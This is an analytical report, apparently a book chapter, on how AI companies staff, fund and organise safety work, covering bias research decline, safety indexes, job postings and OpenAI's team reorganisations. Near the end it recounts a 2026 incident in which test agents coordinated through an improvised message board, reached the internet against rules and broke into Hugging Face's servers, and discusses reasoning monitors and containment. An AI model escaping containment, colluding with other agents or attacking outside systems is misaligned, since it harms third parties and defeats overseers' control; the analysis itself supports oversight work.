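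It is too early to say whether the decline has continued. In the third quarter of 2025, the average score for bias jumped from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest since early 2023. That quarter had only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could have caused the jump.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop models or evaluations, five of them at companies. One company employee said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies that "don't want to make themselves look bad" report nothing.

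Sensitive content gets more attention because it threatens a company's reputation and is easier to measure. A chatbot that uses a racial slur is more likely to make headlines than one that gives women slightly worse career advice. A company employee described the other subjects as "fairly nebulous", and a university researcher said that bias depends so much on context that no real evaluations of it exist. The greater attention to sensitive content fits the multitask model, though here the competition is partly between different kinds of societal impact.

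### Crowding out and its rivals

Reuel and colleagues quote no one who gives as a reason that security or alignment took the money or staff. The closest is an interviewee at a non-profit who mentioned a shortage of research staff. Saying that bias isn't a priority also implies that something else is, but that could as easily be the next product as another kind of safety.

Strauss and colleagues blame a version of crowding out. They think corporate research reflects both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of immediate harms. Their data fit this explanation, since alignment papers increased as bias papers declined. But they don't test whether the companies that expanded alignment research most also cut bias research most. Reuel and colleagues can't test this either, because they scored only societal impact and left out subjects such as biosecurity.

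Commercial secrecy is another possible explanation. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research output fell broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. General secrecy would reduce papers on every subject, so it can't explain why alignment gained and bias lost. It explains much better how little companies publish about environmental and financial costs, because revealing how much energy was used to train a model helps rivals estimate its size and cost.

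Companies may also fear that their own findings will be used against them in court. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of how people use a model can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which companies don't want to publicise. The fear of lawsuits is plausible for bias, because a published test showing that a model favours white job applicants could help a rejected applicant sue.

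The evidence on copyright is less supportive. AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so companies had a strong reason to avoid the subject. They published two papers on it, but the universities, which had no lawsuits to fear, published only three. These counts are tiny, and the keyword search may have missed papers, but they give little reason to think that lawyers were holding back a large body of corporate research.

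Another possibility is that the old benchmarks became saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores close to the top and the results no longer distinguish good models from bad ones. Some bias benchmarks correlate with general capability, which suggests that they partly test reading ability. Newer models may well have saturated these benchmarks, in which case dropping them would be sensible.

But saturation is at most part of the explanation. Energy use has no top score, yet environmental reporting fell furthest. Outsiders also kept testing for bias, and their sources in Reuel and colleagues' sample contain 465 evaluations of it. A company that still cared about bias could have replaced saturated tests with newer ones.

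Finally, companies may still do the work without publishing it. Content moderation and filtering are among the most widely used safeguards, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on them in their whole dataset. Counting papers can therefore greatly understate how much companies work on a safeguard.

About 13% of the first-party evaluations in Reuel and colleagues' dataset came out after the model's release. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. Late results are much less useful to a customer who has already chosen a model, but they show that a company that leaves a section of its release report empty hasn't necessarily abandoned the subject.

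These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones probably apply to different subjects. For environmental costs, secrecy and reputation seem sufficient. For bias, the interviews suggest that politics and low commercial value are reasons. Alignment work may also have crowded out bias research, but this is unproven. Staff numbers would help to test this, because a company that has only stopped publishing will still employ its bias researchers.

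### What a single score hides

Suppose one company scores 90 for security, 50 for alignment and 40 for societal impact, while another scores 40, 50 and 90. Both average 60, so customers who see only the average can't tell that they should avoid the second company if they mainly fear data theft, or the first if they mainly fear discrimination.

Any formula that treats the three aims alike gives these two companies the same score. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises uneven results, but it still gives both companies about 56.

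The average also affects what a company does next. Suppose the first company could gain ten points on security by hiring one engineer, or ten points on societal impact by hiring three researchers. Either would raise its average from 60 to about 63. If managers care only about the average, they will hire the engineer, even though security is already the company's best result.

The best-known public score of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the edition of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall grade. These are the results for the top six companies, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0:

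| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
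| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |

Meta came fourth overall, clearly ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it got a D- on current harms, while they each got a C-. One expert cited Meta's problems with children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. Meta made up for this with better grades for assessing risks, publishing a safety framework and sharing information. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) correctly reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, but this could easily give parents the wrong idea.

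Current harms count for only a sixth of the overall grade, so even a very bad result would have a limited effect. If Anthropic's B- in that domain fell to zero, its overall score would drop from 2.66 to about 2.2, and it would still rank second, ahead of Google DeepMind.

The domains also don't match the three aims. "Current harms" covers privacy, general safety benchmarks, resistance to misuse, the marking of AI-generated content and military use, so a good grade there could come from blocking attackers or from protecting users' data. "Existential safety" includes both alignment research and a company's support for outside researchers.

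The index almost entirely omits the protection of model weights. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in this because they rarely disclose it. A company could therefore top the index despite poor defences against theft. The institute also acknowledges that its grade for current harms omits much that is hard to quantify, such as effects on education and the concentration of power. So the index has the same problem as the companies' own reports, in that subjects with little published evidence have little effect on the result.

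The institute prints all the domain grades alongside the average, so readers can rank the companies by whatever concerns them most. Roytburg and Miller suggest another remedy, a joint benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attacks and treats groups fairly. But someone would still have to decide how much bias to allow, and security engineers and bias researchers may well disagree about that.

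## Team sizes, computing budgets and job postings

If alignment crowds out work on bias, bias researchers should be losing colleagues, money or computing power. To check this, we would need figures on all three for each area of safety work at the same company over several years. Most public figures come from journalists or former employees and describe one team at one moment.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

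In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which researchers need for experiments and companies need to train and run their products.

OpenAI closed the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it never got close to 20%. Executives also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

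OpenAI's promise of 20% covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total could fall well below 20% as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or five a year for four years. If OpenAI used 50 units in the first year and 500 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 10% to 1%.

The timing was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get equal amounts each year or most of the total in the fourth. According to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's later summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team got only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. Getting that share in the first year would not have broken the promise if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the total in the fourth. The refused requests and the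 team's closure with more than three years still to go are stronger evidence against OpenAI.

Outsiders could notice the shortfall only because OpenAI had promised the computing power for one specific aim. If it had promised 20% to "safety", it could have counted the chips that run its content filters and might truthfully have reported meeting the target.

This is weak evidence that one safety aim takes resources from another. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Kahn quotes nobody who thought the chips had gone to security or societal impact. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed rigorous testing and "world-class security", so some resources may have moved to other safety work, but Altman and Brockman gave no figures.

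Kahn's sources also thought the team had depended heavily on its other co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. He stopped working at OpenAI after voting to fire Altman in November 2023. A small team might be less vulnerable to losing one person if it belonged to a large safety unit with a powerful head. But the head would then decide how to divide the unit's computing power between alignment and everything else.

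### How many people work on each aim

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed. A later team, Mission Alignment, had six, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a much weaker source than Kahn's reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI closed Mission Alignment too, in February 2026.

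These two numbers don't show that OpenAI cut its alignment research by three quarters. Mission Alignment's task was to turn safety principles into daily practice, not to research how to control powerful systems. OpenAI also told the remaining members of Superalignment that it would give them other jobs in the company, and some may have continued similar work there. Others left, and in August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight people among those who had left OpenAI's long-term safety research, including co-founder John Schulman. Journalists find it easier to count prominent people who leave than new people who join, so such reports can make a decline look worse than it is.

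The clearest figure on societal impact staffing is for Anthropic. In December 2025, The Verge reported in *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* that nine of the company's more than 2,000 employees, less than half a percent, worked on its Societal Impacts team. But the total includes sales staff and data-centre engineers, so the percentage doesn't show whether the team was small compared with the alignment or security teams.

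It doesn't show a trend either. Pasricha estimates in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information, that Anthropic had only about 300 employees in December 2023. The Societal Impacts team could have tripled since then and still be a smaller share of the company.

Other Anthropic employees work on societal impact too. Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* to manage teams on radicalisation, child safety, users' wellbeing and manipulation. These teams belong to Safeguards, which sets and enforces limits on how people use Anthropic's models. The Verge found no team at OpenAI directly equivalent to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, but Zoë Hitzig studied AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI before Anthropic hired her in 2026.

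In March 2026, Anthropic brought Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team together in a new Anthropic Institute. The Decoder put the institute's staff at around 30, more than three times The Verge's figure for societal-impact staff three months earlier. Most of the apparent growth could come from adding two existing teams, one of which studies cyberattacks and biological weapons.

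| Figure | Date | Aim | Share or count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured, promised to Superalignment | July 2023 | Alignment | Share |
| 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, reportedly received | Before May 2024 | Alignment | Share |
| About 25 people on Superalignment | May 2024 | Alignment | Count |
| Nine of more than 2,000 Anthropic staff on Societal Impacts | December 2025 | Societal impact | Share, under 0.5% |
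| Six people on OpenAI's Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Safety principles in general | Count |
| Around 30 people at the Anthropic Institute | March 2026 | Security and societal impact | Count |

None of these figures covers the staff who protect models and data from intruders. The shares also have different denominators, so comparing 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power with 0.5% of Anthropic's staff does not show that alignment gets more resources than societal impact.

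### Counting job openings

Job listings include security work, and they show how much a count of "safety" jobs depends on the definition. In 2026, OpenAI's careers page listed 817 openings, each with its department.

| Department | Openings | Share of all openings |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 33 | 4.0% |
| Trust & Safety | 15 | 1.8% |
| Safety Systems | 12 | 1.5% |
| Alignment | 3 | 0.4% |

OpenAI was hiring for 15 jobs in safety if only Safety Systems and Alignment count. Adding Trust & Safety brings the total to 30, and adding Security as well brings it to 63. All three totals are defensible, but the largest is more than four times the smallest. A company that announced only its total "safety headcount" could use any of these definitions, and outsiders could not check the number or tell which aim the people worked on.

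Department names are only a rough guide to the work a job involves. Six of the 33 Security openings were for privacy engineers, whose work belongs at least partly to societal impact. Four of the 15 Trust & Safety openings concerned advertising. OpenAI listed a software engineer for young people's wellbeing under Applied AI Engineering, and a "Safety Transparency Editor" under Marketing. Researchers who study models' internal computations could apply to either Alignment or Safety Systems.

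No department on the list had a name like "societal impact". One job title mentioned fairness and bias, but OpenAI listed it under People Systems & Operations, so the job may have concerned how the company treats its staff and applicants.

Anthropic divides the work differently. Its undated *Join our team* page listed 18 job titles containing "Safeguards", three containing "Alignment", three containing "Frontier Red Team" and two containing "Societal Impacts". Anthropic advertised for a privacy researcher under Safeguards, whereas OpenAI listed most privacy jobs under Security. OpenAI's security department would therefore look larger than Anthropic's in a comparison, partly because it includes privacy.

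Openings are also a poor measure of team size. A team may advertise because it is growing or because its members keep leaving, and a fully staffed team may not advertise. OpenAI's three alignment openings could come from a department of ten people or a hundred.

### What seven postings ask for

A job posting shows what work a company wants done, what it calls that work and often which department will manage it. It doesn't show whether the company hired anyone, what budget they received or whether executives listened to them. Companies also write postings to attract applicants, so they have reason to make a job sound important.

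This comparison uses seven job postings from 2025 and 2026, chosen to cover different aims. The sample is too small and selective to show how common any arrangement is. Four postings are from OpenAI: *Head of Preparedness* (2025); *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*; *Program Manager, Safety*; and *Technical Lead, Safety Research*. One is from Anthropic, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*. Two are from Google DeepMind: *Emerging Impacts Manager* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* (2026).

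| Posting | Department or team | Aims named | Measure of success | Role in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Safety Systems | Severe harm, mainly misuse | Precise, robust and scalable tests | Makes sure test results inform launch decisions |
| OpenAI: Threat Modeler | Safety Systems | Severe misuse, loss of control, self-improving AI | Broad coverage of threats | None stated |
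| OpenAI: Program Manager | Safety Systems | Safety risks in general | None stated | Tracks safety reviews before launch |
| OpenAI: Technical Lead | Safety Systems | Misuse and misalignment | Milestones and tests that the employee develops | Adds safety improvements to products |
| Anthropic: Frontier Red Team | Policy | Societal risks, including national security | None stated | Helps shape product, safeguard and training decisions |
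| Google DeepMind: Emerging Impacts Manager | None stated | Ethics, safety and effects on society | None stated | Reviews projects and advises a council |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Mitigations | Gemini Safety | Misuse, including cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation | None stated | Builds defences for launches |

None of the seven postings contains a numerical target, so we can't tell from them which aims a company would reward most. None gives the employee the power to stop a release. An eighth posting, from Anthropic, comes closest to giving the employee an operational role in releases. The employee would "own end-to-end safeguards readiness for model launches" and would have to balance the filters' use of computing capacity against delays for users. This is authority over how the defences work, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as authority over whether to launch.

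The OpenAI postings bundle security and alignment quite closely, at least for severe harms. The threat modeler has to consider both people who might misuse a model and models that might escape human control. The Preparedness team also monitors whether misuse safeguards, alignment tools and security measures are keeping up with future threats. OpenAI seems to group problems by how bad they could get. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies grouping them by how easy they are to measure, which would put alignment with societal impact instead.

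Bias is mostly missing from this bundle. For the technical lead job, OpenAI wanted experience in areas such as "fairness & biases", but the duties it described concern misuse, misalignment and serious mistakes. A bias specialist could therefore get the job and spend no time on bias, so anyone who counted the department's bias experts could overestimate its work on bias.

Google DeepMind's emerging impacts manager would cover societal effects more directly, by reviewing projects early and presenting the results to the company's responsibility and safety council. The company also advertised for an *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* to do policy work on persuasion and personalisation, in a team called Responsible Development & Innovation. A broad label evidently doesn't prevent a company from assigning someone to societal questions.

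### A red team in a policy department

The Frontier Red Team posting is the broadest of the seven. Anthropic describes the team as a technical research group inside its Policy organisation. Its focus for 2026 is self-improving and highly autonomous AI, especially AI with "cyber-physical capabilities", the ability to act in the physical world, for example through robots. The new researcher, however, would study "societal risks" to national security, business, privacy, infrastructure and personal relationships.

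The sample projects span security, alignment and societal impact. In one, the researcher would let an AI system run a business, then look for similar businesses in the real world. This could show both whether the system pursues its owner's goals and how such businesses affect the economy. Another is a benchmark of national security capabilities, which mainly concerns misuse. In a third, the researcher would look for signs that people are using AI to expand movements that rely on social control, which is both misuse and a harm to society.

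Bundling makes sense for projects like these because one experiment can produce evidence on several aims. It also leaves one researcher with a huge choice of problems. Anthropic asks for someone who can build a research programme from scratch and finish projects quickly, so the researcher may well favour questions that allow a quick demonstration. For example, a simulated shop can fail within weeks, but the effects of AI on people's relationships may take years to appear.

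An outsider could classify this job in several ways. The team's description on Anthropic's research page suggests mostly security work. The posting lists the team under Policy, but the work it describes for this researcher concerns societal questions. Another posting for the same team, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, appears in one job feed under "AI Research & Engineering". A count of Anthropic's security staff could include both people, one or neither.

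The pay, at least, gives no sign that Anthropic values the societal work less than the cyber work. Anthropic offered $320,000 to $850,000 a year for the researcher on emerging risks, and the job feed lists $320,000 to $485,000 for the cyber position. The wider range may only mean that Anthropic would consider more senior applicants, and pay also depends on what rival employers offer.

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness has a narrower job, more clearly tied to product launches. The role pays a base salary of $555,000. The person leads a "small, high-impact team" and carries out OpenAI's safety framework for severe harms, with cyberattacks and biological risks as the main examples. The duties include building tests, working out how an attack might happen and overseeing the defences. OpenAI expects the tests to work "across rapid product cycles".

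The difference in influence could matter more than the difference in scope. Suppose each employee discovers a serious problem shortly before a launch. OpenAI's head of preparedness has an explicit duty to bring test results into the launch decision. Anthropic's researcher is supposed to "shape" decisions about products, safeguards and training, but Anthropic doesn't explain how in the posting, and other teams would have to act on the finding. Anthropic may have a procedure for this that it didn't include in the posting. If it doesn't, the researcher could study a very wide range of harms without being able to delay the launch of a model that causes one of them.

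## Reorganisations at AI companies

OpenAI has repeatedly split, merged and closed its safety teams since 2023, and journalists have covered most of these changes. The changes show which aims the company thought belonged together and who had to decide when those aims conflicted, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the work got better or worse.

### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

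By the end of 2023, OpenAI had three main safety teams, each with its own leader. Superalignment looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Safety Systems, under Lilian Weng, worked on guardrails and tests for OpenAI's models. Preparedness checked models for "catastrophic risks" before release, according to The Information. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, had set it up that year. This structure separated work on aligning future systems from work on preventing misuse of current ones. No team worked mainly on societal impact, though Preparedness looked at AI's powers of persuasion. OpenAI also kept the older name "trust and safety" for a department that was still hiring in 2026.

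Much of this structure was gone by the end of 2024. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May. Within weeks it announced a board committee on safety and security, led by Altman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board*). In July it moved Mądry to research on reasoning. OpenAI told staff this was a bigger role, but The Information's source thought it looked much less prominent than his old one. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness.

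Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024. He had led its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. When he resigned, he said that no leading lab was ready. He also cited publishing restrictions as one reason for leaving. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI closed the team and spread its staff among other teams.

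By then OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's task as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it was hardly a replacement for Superalignment. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". He resigned that July, days before news broke that the head of Safety Systems was also leaving, according to Gizmodo.

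Preparedness changed most often. In April 2025, Candela announced that he had stopped running it and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI's spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. But the company had centralised "all governance" of safety under a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, oversaw decisions about which safeguards a model needed.

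OpenAI then partly reversed this by advertising for a new head of Preparedness in 2025 and hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team in February 2026.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | What it joined or separated | Who was in charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Superalignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness work side by side | Separated alignment of future systems from misuse of current ones | Sutskever and Leike; Weng; Mądry |
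| May 2024 | Superalignment closes | Moved the remaining researchers to other teams | John Schulman led alignment until August |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes | Spread its staff among other teams | The heads of those teams |
| Early 2025 | Several teams share preparedness work, and the Safety Advisory Group takes over governance | Separated testing from deciding | Agarwal |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closes, and Preparedness gets a new head | Brought severe risks back under one person | Scandinaro |
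| Early July 2026 | Safety teams move under a vice president of research and safety | Joined misuse safeguards with alignment research | Mia Glaese |
| Late July 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks get separate leads | Separated severe risks by subject | Saachi Jain |

### Safety moves under research

The merger of July 2026 is the clearest case of bundling in this history. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving after a reorganisation. WIRED, which saw a memo from the chief research officer, Mark Chen, reported that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her.

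This put the people who build safeguards against misuse under the same executive as the people who work on alignment, but it didn't bring in everything OpenAI calls safety. OpenAI's careers page listed Security as a separate department in 2026, so the staff who keep intruders out probably reported to someone else. Societal impact is harder to place. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left that summer after less than a year, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* noted, and it is unclear who took over her work.

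Jain seems to be the most senior person responsible only for safety under the new arrangement. Everyone above her is also responsible for making research succeed. Heidecke's job had the same scope as hers, so the merger may have changed less for the head of Safety Systems than the headlines implied. According to The Next Web, this is the second time in under two years that OpenAI has placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

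### Was Preparedness disbanded?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI gave responsibility for biological risks, cyberattacks and other areas to senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

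OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, the "head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree that separate people are in charge of separate subjects, but differ on whether this still counts as a team. OpenAI can reasonably say it does, because the leads share a boss. But that boss is also responsible for the rest of Safety Systems, whereas Scandinaro ran only Preparedness. OpenAI seems to have removed the one manager whose whole job was to compare severe risks with one another.

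That could matter for threats that involve more than one subject. Suppose a model doesn't know enough biology to design a dangerous virus, but can hack into a laboratory that stores one. The biology lead might clear the model because it knows too little biology. The cyber lead might treat the laboratory like any other hacking target, without considering what it stores. Jain could put the two findings together, but only if both leads bring them to her and she has the time.

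Splitting the work by subject has the advantage that each subject has a lead, so everyone knows whom to ask. The 2025 arrangement split it by type of task, and when one team tests for everything and another builds every safeguard, nobody in particular is responsible for biological weapons. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, dividing up a long list of goals also helped, but less so when one department's decisions affected another's. Safeguards against hacking and against biological weapons affect each other because both change how often the same model refuses requests.

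OpenAI's rules on severe risks kept working through the reorganisation. In August it found that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It paused some training for two weeks, its first such pause (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). TNW had suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced the next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. In early October, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). This is encouraging, though OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, and the tests could owe a lot to work the Preparedness team did before July.

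News reports since August describe no further change in who runs these teams. The shared name is also still in use. In November 2026, OpenAI put both a tool for stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers under the "Safety" heading in its *Safety* news listing, which had a separate heading for "Security".

### Inside the research department or outside it

Mark Chen justified the July merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Greg Brockman similarly promised "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

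Timing is a good argument for having testers work alongside researchers. Suppose a model takes ten weeks to train and should go on sale a week later. If testers first see the finished model and find a flaw that takes three weeks to fix, they have to ask for a two-week delay. Testers working alongside the researchers might find the same flaw in week six, and the researchers could fix it before training ends, avoiding a fight over the launch date.

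A central team can also become a place where warnings "go to be filed", as TNW puts it. Its members assess systems that other people build, and the builders may not read the assessments. TNW adds that many security organisations have moved their staff into engineering teams for this reason and considered it an improvement.

Critics reply that safety staff inside a research department are less independent and have less power to delay or block a product. In the example above, the testers will still find some flaws only in week ten. They then need a senior person willing to argue for a delay, but their own manager now has a launch to deliver. The multitask problem partly supports this worry, because an executive responsible for both research and safety can point to a launch more easily than to a harm that was prevented.

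However, somebody always has to weigh a safety concern against a launch, if only the chief executive. Embedding moves that decision further down the company. The decision-maker will know more about the model and can act faster, but fewer people will hear about the disagreement. With a separate team, a dispute has to go to an executive whom both sides can lobby, and it is more likely to leave a written record. TNW makes a similar point about accountability. Regulators, reporters and staff could point to a named team afterwards, whereas OpenAI hasn't said who the subject leads are.

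A company can combine the two by separating where people work from whom they report to. A factory's auditor may work on the factory floor every day but report to head office, so that the factory manager can't set the auditor's pay. Similarly, an AI developer could seat its testers with the researchers and let a head of safety outside research decide their promotions. The structure OpenAI described in August resembles this at one level, because the subject leads report to a head of safety. But according to the July memo, she reports to the executive in charge of research.

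None of these arguments depends much on whether security, alignment and societal impact belong together. OpenAI could have moved each into research separately, or kept all three in one department outside it. The July merger joined alignment to misuse work and, at the same time, joined both to research. If misuse work suffers in the next few years, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

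### What the order of events can't prove

The order of events is compatible with a steady retreat from safety, with one aim pushing out the others, and with much more ordinary explanations.

In 2026, OpenAI lost leaders in other areas as well as safety. TNW cites Business Insider's count of 12 executives who left during the year, including Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer. The company had also lost its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests", and OpenAI closed its video app Sora. Axios' sources attributed the personnel changes to strategy before a stock market listing, and one called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. A company insider has an interest in describing the changes that way. But if sales and finance also lost leaders, the loss of safety leaders alone doesn't show that OpenAI cared less about safety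 than about other work.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, either. During the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, said that other teams were continuing some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He also listed separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and the written rules for model behaviour, and about 200 people worked on safety in total. Kolter had a reason to defend the company, and "some" could mean very little. The total also doesn't show how many people worked on each aim, or whether the number had risen or fallen.

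The July merger can't have been a response to OpenAI's discovery that its own models were linked to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made that link on 20 July, more than a week after WIRED reported the merger. The breakup of Preparedness came after the discovery, but OpenAI may have planned it as part of the same reorganisation, so the timing doesn't show that it was a response.

Tracking where team members went after a reorganisation would be more informative than tracking team names. If 20 of Superalignment's roughly 25 members were still doing alignment research at OpenAI a year after it closed, the closure changed little except the name and the manager. If only five were, OpenAI lost most of the team's knowledge. A former employee with a list of colleagues could check this in an afternoon for Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

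The reorganisations might also have harmed every aim at once. Since 2023, Preparedness has had three heads, and for much of 2025 the work belonged to several teams. Each new manager needs time to learn the job, and staff must relearn who can approve what. The Financial Times reported frustration and burnout, and one of its sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough. If constant change is the main problem, neither one joint team nor several separate ones will do well until OpenAI keeps its structure stable for a few years.

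### A breach that belonged to two teams

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. This was a security failure because the test environment didn't contain the models, and also an alignment failure because no one had told them to attack anybody. The incident therefore shows fairly well how a company handles a problem that no single team is responsible for.

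OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal software store. The staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test.

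On 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to the software store. They took it offline, fixed the vulnerability they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. A day later the agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response hadn't grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered.

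One explanation is that the division between teams hid the problem. The event of 5 July looked to a security engineer like a compromised server, which the engineer would rightly patch. An alignment researcher would have asked why agents with separate tasks were helping one another. OpenAI leans towards this explanation. It concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that a response may need people from alignment, safety, security and the later stages of model training.

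But the responders to the 27 June alarm did see the message board, and the leaders who handled the next incident eight days later still didn't hear about it. The information was lost within incident response, so merging incident response with alignment wouldn't necessarily have helped. OpenAI also doesn't say which team noticed the agents in May, so we can't tell whether that warning was lost between departments or inside one.

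OpenAI's remedy was to bundle incident response without merging the departments. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure will specify which behaviour requires an alarm, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. Forlini reported that the new monitoring tools alert safety, security and research staff together. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the test or training run.

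This looks like a sensible compromise. Police and firefighters can both respond to a plane crash without sharing a chief because they have agreed in advance who commands at the scene. The compromise also fits the McCombs article's rule of integrating where one activity serves several goals. Deciding whether to stop a runaway agent serves both security and alignment, unlike most of the two groups' other work.

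The incident also provides some evidence that security and alignment are complements in the staff's daily work. OpenAI has tools, based on alignment research, that read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or cheating, but it hadn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because during its review OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch exactly the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. Security work does less for alignment, since stronger containment restricts a misaligned agent without changing what it tries to do. Researchers who studied the incident likewise thought that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar ones, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

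In the earlier worked example, a break-in drew a joint team away from bias work. In this case, OpenAI says it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment together. It acknowledged that this delayed its most advanced research, and it expects the new controls to add about 20% to the computing cost of some training. The alarm therefore seems to have helped security and alignment but slowed the building of new models. OpenAI did not say how societal-impact work was affected. If a bias researcher spent August on server security, that would be a clear case of crowding out, but outsiders would never see it.

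### Three dismissals and a resignation

Security and alignment staff can also want opposite things, for example when deciding how much to tell outsiders about a model's flaws. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 may be one such conflict.

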